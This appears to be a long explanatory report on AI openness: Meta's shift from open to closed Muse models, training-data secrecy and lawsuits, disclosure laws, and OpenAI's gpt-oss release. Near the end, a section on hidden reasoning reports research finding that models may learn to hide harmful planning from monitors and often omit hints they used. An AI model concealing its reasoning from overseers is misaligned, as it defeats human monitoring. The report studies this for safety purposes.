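Meta's commercial position had changed more clearly than the danger of open models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed many users, and critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the answers to standard tests. DeepSeek's R1 had already shown how quickly a Chinese lab could compete with free models. In June Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. It offered some researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Two weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, the *New York Times* reported that Wang's group had discussed dropping Meta's largest open model for a closed one. Meta had delayed the open model because it performed poorly.

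### Muse Spark, the closed successor

Wang's group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model in April 2026, and Meta kept the weights.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta offered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Free use through Meta's app and website; an API preview for selected partners |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Use through a paid API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Use through a paid API |
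| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under a standard open-source licence |
| October | Muse Wonder | A closed model |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under a licence that Meta wrote |

Besides withholding Muse Spark's weights, Meta did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For Llama 3.1, Meta had published the size and design and a long paper on the training. Meta did say that more than a thousand doctors had helped prepare Muse Spark's training data for health questions.

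Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the release as a clean break with Llama. But Zuckerberg wrote the same day on Meta's social network Threads that the Muse family would include open models in future.

Many developers were unhappy with Meta's move away from open weights. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in July that for a lot of people the change had "landed as a loss", because Meta had made open weights mainstream. He understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it. Many developers had planned their products around free successors to the Llama models, which Meta had never been obliged to supply. Because the weights were open, they could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated.

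According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang said in October that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. He said this six months after the Muse Spark launch, and he was describing a general policy rather than any danger in that model.

Commercial motives seem to explain Meta's April decision to keep Muse Spark closed better than safety concerns do. The model came fourth on a broad index of AI ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and it was weaker at coding, the skill that matters most for hacking. Meta later published the weights of a newer version. It gave that version extra safety training first, so safety could still explain part of the delay. But Meta had also spent heavily on its new lab, and a Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review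 described the new models as ones that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for.

By July Meta was selling other businesses access to its models at low prices. Zuckerberg said that other labs had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Meta could subsidise its models with advertising revenue. In 2024 Zuckerberg had used free weights to put pressure on the same competitors.

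Muse Spark 1.2 came with an even cheaper option. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* gives its price as $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with the standard $1.25. In return, customers let Meta train future models on what they typed and what the model answered. Meta can offer this deal only on a model it runs as a service, because someone who downloads a model and runs it themselves pays Meta nothing and sends it no data.

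### Muse Glimmer and the promise of August

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a good laptop. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. According to Verdict, a business news site, Meta said it had assessed the model for open release under its own safety framework.

Developers were pleased, particularly with the licence, Apache 2.0, a standard one that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face described the model as open source in the headline of *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). But the model was open-weight rather than fully open, since Meta withheld some of the ingredients, as Bloomberg noted.

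On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued that the main danger was a few institutions controlling superintelligence. He found it odd that people who thought AI would make humans irrelevant were hurrying to build it. He also distrusted the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a small group should hold it, because absolute power has rarely turned out well. He proposed spreading the technology so widely that nobody could dominate.

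This repeated the balance-of-power argument of 2024, which is weak where attack is easier than defence. Most of the products he described also fell short of the principle. He promised everyone a personal agent and free or affordable use of Meta's AI, with an auction to set the price of extra computing. Billions of people could use these services while Meta ran the machines and set the rules, so they would spread the benefits of AI but little of the control. Open weights would spread more of the control, but only to people with the hardware and skill to run them.

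Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Zuckerberg also used the essay to oppose restrictions on foreign open models and ask Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. He also defended distillation, though the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

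Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* stressed that Zuckerberg himself would no longer make these decisions. The promise addressed a complaint, shared by safety advocates and open-source developers, that one executive can change the policy at will. Its value depends on what the criteria are and whether the board ever refuses a release.

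Zuckerberg's essay came at an awkward time, because a Meta model had hacked another company only days before, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Other reporters focused on Meta's business interests. 404 Media wrote that Zuckerberg publishes such essays to benefit Meta, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called the company's AI strategy "struggling". Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support. Open weights gave Meta a way to stand out while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better closed models.

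Meta's one specific commitment that day was to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, in the coming weeks.

### Did Meta publish the weights?

It did, on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The name did not show whether this was the promised model, and Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms in its title that it was version 1.2. Many observers suspected that safety training had damaged the published model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also thought it was version 1.2, which Meta had trained further for safety, lowering its score on the Artificial Analysis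 index by about one point.

People who download the weights get none of the filters that Meta can put around its own service, so Meta used extra training to try to make the model itself resist misuse, and advised users to add their own filters. This helps against casual misuse and careless deployment, but it may not stop someone who fine-tunes the model to remove the safeguards, as Gade and colleagues did with Llama 2.

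Meta said the model met the thresholds its safety framework sets for release. The announcement did not mention the board that was supposed to approve the criteria.

A rich hobbyist could run the model, which Meta demonstrated on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model fits in their combined memory at one byte per weight, which takes 816 gigabytes, but not at two bytes, which would take 1,632. Two years earlier, Llama 3.1 405B was half the size but needed a rack of specialised chips to run well.

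The licence was much less generous than Glimmer's. Chen (2026) mentioned its conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, and Lambert set out the main ones. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must follow Meta's acceptable use rules. A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement to offer products built on the model, although companies may use it freely for internal work and research.

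That threshold comes to $240 million a year, which thousands of companies exceed. The Llama 2 limit of 700 million users had kept out a few giant rivals. The new threshold lets Meta release the weights and still seek payment from ordinary large businesses, including those that host the model and sell access to it. Lambert notes that other open-weight developers have adopted similar limits to take a share of such sales.

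According to Lambert, the conditions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely use that output to train another model. In August Zuckerberg had defended the right to learn from anything one can observe, but Meta apparently wanted some control over what others learned from Muse. Lambert expected many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but thought the uncertainty might still drive some developers to other models.

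European law may have given Meta another reason to release open models. The EU's AI Act excuses the makers of open-source models from some paperwork unless a model poses a "systemic risk", and Kitson suggests that Meta's strategy fits this exemption. The exemption fits Glimmer well, but it is doubtful that it covers Muse Spark Open, because it requires a genuinely open licence.

Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but Lambert placed it behind two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, released in July and August. It therefore probably added little risk, since a criminal who wanted a capable model without supervision could already download a better one. The Chinese lead also helped Meta's political case. Wang told reporters that open-source AI would come to dominate and that its centre should stay in the United States, and he welcomed the prospect of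 Chinese developers using Meta's model. By 2026 Meta was presenting the spread of its weights abroad as an American success, although senators had worried in 2023 about who might get hold of them.

Meta still kept its best model to itself. A few days before publishing Muse Spark Open, it had announced Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranked close to the best from OpenAI and Google. As Kitson points out, Zuckerberg had recently said on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. A company has both safety and commercial reasons to hold back its strongest model, which is the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to sell, so it is hard to tell from the Muse Wonder decision which mattered more to Meta. The decision to close the original Muse Spark is more revealing, because at the time that model was neither the most capable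 available nor, on any evidence Meta gave, particularly dangerous.

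## Why do labs disclose so little about their training data?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, training data and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores for more than thirty exams but describes the training data in half a sentence, as a mix of publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties.

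Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked those reasons the next day. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected that to change. Asked why OpenAI had given up its earlier openness, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from a talk published that April, he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among AI's builders. He still thought it would be irresponsible to open the very powerful models of the future, but said current models were not that capable.

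The safety argument applies more to weights than to training data, but a rival could use a list of the websites and books that went into a model. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. Some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared copyright suits. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that its data included no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

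### What outsiders want the data for

Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the software company Nomic AI, complained that people cannot tell where a model will fail unless they know what it was trained on. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. A model trained on little Swahili, or on little writing by women, has similar gaps, which its users may not notice.

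Researchers also need the data to judge scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to compare models. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, in GPT-4's training data, and it dropped that benchmark from its results. It also recalculated each exam score without the questions that appeared in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. These were sensible checks, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat them.

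Scientists who want to know why one model is better than another would like to change one ingredient and retrain, but they can't do that without knowing the ingredients. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right as a company to keep its methods private, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

Researchers can recover a little of what a lab withholds. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes a method that starts from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a model to read. To build a common kind of tokenizer, a developer takes a sample of text, merges the two symbols that most often appear side by side into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on what was common in the sample. If the sample is full of computer code,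 merges typical of code appear early. Researchers can compare the order with counts from known kinds of text to estimate what share of the sample each kind made up.

Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and adding 27,744 of its own. The researchers estimated that 48.5% of the text used to create the added merges was in languages other than English and 30.2% was code. For the first LLaMA, their estimate differed widely from the proportions Meta had published. This does not prove Meta misreported anything, because a developer can build the tokenizer from one sample and train the model on another. A novelist also can't use the method to find out whether a particular novel was in the data.

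### How naming Books3 led to a lawsuit

Meta listed each source of its training data, and that source's share of the mixture, in *LLaMA* (2023), its paper on the model of the same name. Meta said it used only data that was "publicly available, and compatible with open sourcing". Books made up 4.5% of the mixture. They came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and Books3, a section of EleutherAI's dataset The Pile. Meta trained the model on most of the text once, but on the books about twice.

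The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta on 7 July 2023. Their complaint, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), used public documents to connect that one line to their books. EleutherAI's paper of December 2020 described Books3 as 108 gigabytes of text copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site that the complaint calls a notorious "shadow library". The person who assembled Books3 had said publicly that it held all of Bibliotik, or 196,640 books. Anyone could download Books3, so the writers could search it for their titles, which they found.

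The same three authors sued OpenAI that day with much less evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had mentioned two collections of books without saying where they came from, and the plaintiffs argued from the size of the larger one that it must have come from pirate libraries. Withholding the origin did not prevent the suit, but the plaintiffs had to infer it. Meta's paper on Llama 2, which no longer named its sources, came out only eleven days after the suits, so Meta may well have decided to stop naming them before anybody sued.

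Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025. By then thirteen authors were suing, and the evidence went well beyond Books3 because the lawsuit had forced Meta to hand over internal records. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reports that Meta had tried to license books from publishers, gave up when this proved harder than expected, and downloaded them from pirate libraries.

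In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria held that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. But he wrote that such copying will be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He concluded that the authors had "made the wrong arguments", since they had hardly raised this point and had offered no evidence for it.

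Two days earlier, another judge in the same court had also ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but had dismissed the worry about flooded markets. The law firm Fenwick noted this disagreement and said Chhabria had given other authors a roadmap for their own cases. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its pirated copies. Meta still faces a claim that it distributed books while downloading them, since file-sharing programs usually upload pieces of a file as they download it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) gives 25 February 2027 as the date of the next main hearing. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the judge told the authors to wait before appealing against the fair-use ruling. While the law is this unsettled, a lab's lawyers have reason to advise against publishing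 a list of the books it trained on.

### How publishing LAION exposed abuse images

LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. It contained almost six billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption, and Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION also published an estimate of how likely each picture was to be unsafe.

In late 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used those scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to child sexual abuse material. Software compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre helped to verify the matches, so that the researchers did not have to handle the pictures themselves. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline as the findings came out.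 In August 2024 it published a new version, with 2,236 links removed with the help of lists from child-protection organisations.

Openness worked here as its advocates say it does, because an outsider found a serious fault that LAION's filters had missed, and LAION repaired it. But the repair came after Stability AI and others had trained models on the links. People also kept their old copies of the dataset, and until December 2023 anyone with bad intentions could have used LAION's scores the way Thiel did.

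Meta's case is more mixed, because the authors sued over the copying, not the disclosure, though their complaint would have been weaker without the disclosure. In both cases the public learned something important, while the organisation that had been open faced legal fees or damage to its reputation. Other labs could see that staying silent was safer. When disclosure is voluntary, the labs with the worst data gain most from keeping quiet, so the faults that come to light tend to be in the data of the most open organisations.

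### Measuring how much labs disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data. They cover, for example, the five largest sources of each kind of data, what the company paid for licensed material, and whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the data.

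| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers gathered |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports, or for six companies the researchers' own search |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition of the index, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. Its score halved between the second and third editions, and the French lab Mistral's score fell by more than two-thirds.

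The average score fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding several on data, and because some important companies did not submit a report. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2025, AI21 Labs withheld the amounts of computing power and energy it used for training, which it had published in 2024, even though it was one of the top scorers.

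Publishing a model's weights earns a company one point out of 100. Companies with open flagship models scored above average as a group, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models have far more users, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues report that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, and that no company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

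The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Corporate customers may want to know where the data came from before signing a contract, which would give these companies a commercial reason to disclose it, though the index does not test that explanation. The researchers did not expect market forces to improve disclosure much at the other companies on many of these subjects, and suggested that governments consider stepping in.

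### Does open-source AI need open data?

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its first definition of open-source AI. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the code used for training, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system. The developer doesn't have to release the data, but must describe all of it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and state where to get the parts that are public or for sale.

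The OSI defended this compromise with cases in which a developer may lawfully train on data but not share it, such as hospital records. It argued that requiring the data would exclude such models and limit open-source AI to the few subjects for which all the material is free to share. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that the data is to a model what source code is to a program. They argued that a description is a poor substitute because nobody can rebuild the system or fully study it without the data itself.

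People can adapt a model to a new task by fine-tuning its weights, and may never need the original training data. But they do need it to find out why the model has a bias, or to retrain the model without a pirated book. Even the OSI's weaker rule excluded most of the models that companies were calling open source. In its trial assessments, EleutherAI's Pythia and a handful of other research models passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Meta, whose Llama licence the OSI had already rejected, disputed the definition.

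Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, used the word "open-washing" to describe how companies take credit for openness while withholding most of what makes it useful. In 2024 they compared more than 40 text generators on 14 features, including data, code, documentation and licence, and found that many "open source" models shared little besides their weights. They warned that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models would reward the practice. The charge is fair when a company advertises such a model as "open source", but less fair when a developer only calls its model open-weight, since that term implies nothing about data.

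### Disclosure by law

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models on the European market since August 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template requires the names of large public datasets, a general account of licensed, user and synthetic data (text or images that another model produced), and the websites that supplied the most scraped material. Large companies must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of material scraped. A newspaper could learn from that list that a lab had scraped its site, but the list does not identify individual books.

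California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022, even a free one (*Civil Code section 3111*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether any of it is under copyright, whether it contains personal information, and when the developer collected it. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

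OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in fewer than 300 words and does not name a single dataset. It describes the data as trillions of tokens from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic material, some of which "may be protected by copyright". It gives 2021 as the year OpenAI first used its datasets, although GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The date may refer only to the systems that the law covers. *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes Anthropic's document as more structured and predicts that smaller developers will follow these first examples. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) says that both companies left out details they regard as commercially sensitive.

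In the last days of 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI contends that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates its constitutional right to free speech by making it describe how it builds its chatbot Grok. California replies that the summaries are plain facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge their likely biases. It also says xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

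Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals", but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding of "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, sided with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that spread accurate information about products.

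The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. OpenAI's summary is so vague that compliance probably hasn't revealed anyone's trade secrets so far. But nobody yet knows whether California will accept such vague summaries, and xAI's argument would be stronger if the state demanded more detail.

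Some Californian legislators want labs to disclose more, and a second bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that this information often does not exist. Copyright arises automatically, so almost every photograph and blog post on the web has an owner, but no register lists them all. Mullin's group also fears that only the largest companies could afford to try to comply. The first objection is persuasive for scraped web pages but much weaker for books, since anyone who had a copy of Books3 could list its titles.

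### Projects that publish everything

A few developers have published their training data in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its language model OLMo in February 2024 with weights, code and data. The data came from the three-trillion-token collection described in *Dolma* (2024). An appendix to that paper lists what other developers had disclosed about their data. Meta's account of LLaMA was relatively frank, naming its sources and explaining how it removed duplicates, but the appendix's entry for personal information is blank.

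In 2025 the institute added a tool called OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. If the model gives a wrong date, a user may be able to find a document with the same mistake. A match does not prove that the document caused the error, but users of a closed model cannot search for matches at all.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights. The team published the programs needed to rebuild the training data. They excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including older copies of those sites. OLMo and Apertus could therefore both be open about their data, but neither team obtained permission for each text.

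EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile in June 2025 to address that problem. It holds eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, whereas the original Pile included pirated books. The team trained two models with seven billion weights each and found them roughly as good as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. By then those Llama models were about two years old, and companies were training much better ones on many times as much text.

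These projects show that a developer can disclose its training data, but they come from universities and non-profit organisations that don't need to sell their models. IBM is a stronger counterexample to the argument that competition prevents disclosure, because it sells AI to businesses and still scored 95 on the index. However, IBM was not competing to have the most capable chatbot.

### Hidden reasoning and distillation

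When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it also began withholding the model's reasoning and showed users only a summary. It cited competitive advantage and monitoring. If a lab trains a model to make its reasoning presentable, the model may learn to leave out whatever the lab would object to, and the lab can no longer catch it planning something harmful. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid training the reasoning this way, so it might contain material unfit for customers.

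Labs have a commercial reason to withhold their models' step-by-step reasoning, because it is effective material for training other models. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. In May 2025 Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and software developers complained that they could no longer see where their instructions had gone wrong.

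In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. A competitor could train on such a reconstruction without seeing the original reasoning, so hiding the original makes distillation harder but does not prevent it.

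Anthropic drew its evidence from its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. A count of exchanges also does not show how much a Chinese model improved. Critics found it odd that a company that had trained on authors' books without asking objected when others trained on its output. The two cases differ legally because Anthropic's customers accept terms that forbid this use, while authors never had the chance to set terms. The accusations soon became part of the argument in Washington over Chinese models.

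Hiding a model's reasoning hurts safety researchers more than competitors, because researchers can't open thousands of false accounts as competitors can. In July 2025, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that reading a model's reasoning offers a rare chance to notice bad intentions early, and urged developers to preserve that chance. An outside researcher who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the model considered cheating or suspected it was being tested.

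Even the full text of a model's reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic added hints to test questions and identified cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Anthropic could test its competitor's model because DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to everyone. Outsiders can't run the same experiment properly on a model that gives them only summaries, because they can't tell whether a missing hint was absent from the reasoning or only from the summary.

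## Why did OpenAI release open weights again in 2025?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. OpenAI sold o1 only as a service and hid its reasoning, whereas anyone could download R1 and read its reasoning. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* put the resulting fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

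Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit eleven days later. When someone asked about releasing weights, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. Willison (2025) quotes the full reply, in which Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that he also expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years.

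Releasing open weights became a higher priority for OpenAI within two months. On 31 March, Altman said the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). The model would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, although the company had published the weights of some speech and image models in between.

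### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Jokes about OpenAI's name were already common in 2023, but they had not led the company to publish any language model's weights, and that year it withheld even the size of GPT-4. The jokes continued. In March 2024 Elon Musk offered to drop his lawsuit if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI", and Fortune (2025) began a paragraph on the eventual release with "Despite what its name suggests".

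Government support came too late to explain the decision. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged American companies to release open models, appeared on 23 July 2025, almost four months after Altman's announcement. The plan did mean that OpenAI had the administration's support by the time it released the models. At the launch, OpenAI said that open weights made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails", an argument that suited an administration worried about Chinese models.

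Customer demand gave OpenAI a more direct reason to release open weights. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) much the same, adding that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying entirely closed as its lead shrank. A hospital that cannot send patient records to OpenAI would buy little through the API anyway, so offering it a free model would cost OpenAI little revenue.

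OpenAI's leaders had also considered using open weights to hold back competitors. In October 2022, weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email emerged in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) published the passage. It does not prove that Altman had the same motive in 2025, when capable open models were already available and he could no longer deter their release. But OpenAI could still hope to keep developers from building on Chinese models.

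The timing and these statements suggest that competition and customer demand explain the release better than the older complaints about secrecy do. Altman's regret may have been sincere, but he expressed it only after a rival had shown what OpenAI could lose.

### Two delays

OpenAI first aimed to release the model in June. That month Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying the research team had done "something unexpected", according to PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist*. He did not say what it was.

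On 11 July Altman postponed it again, without a new date. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* gives security concerns as the reason. Altman said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out. Outside reviewers later confirmed that OpenAI had extended and rerun its biology tests at their request, which suggests that the safety work was real. The timing might still make a reader suspect that OpenAI wanted time to catch up, since another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released the weights of its powerful Kimi K2 the day Altman announced the delay.

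### What gpt-oss included

OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matches o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, on core reasoning tests. It has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights in just over four bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

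Both models came with the Apache 2.0 licence, code to run them, the tokenizer and a report on their tests. Users could also read the models' full reasoning, which they could not do with o1. OpenAI had not trained that reasoning to look presentable, and hoped researchers would use it to develop ways of monitoring models. But it advised developers not to show customers the raw reasoning, which might contain false or harmful text.

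OpenAI withheld the training data and the training code. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the data as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but names no sources. OpenAI also kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which it launched two days after the open models. In its announcement of the open models, OpenAI directed customers who wanted built-in tools or image support to its paid API.

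### The marginal-risk test

OpenAI relied partly on an estimate of marginal risk to decide whether gpt-oss was safe to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had set out six steps for making such an estimate and applied them to two examples, with very different results.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
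|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who might do harm, and how | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Websites can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
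| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; amateurs can use models tailored to one person |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders adopt the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
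| Result in 2024 | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. A study might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, but not whether a web search gives the same information. The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and the head of the Open Source Initiative, so some of them had a stake in openness. But their method can also count against open models, as the second example shows.

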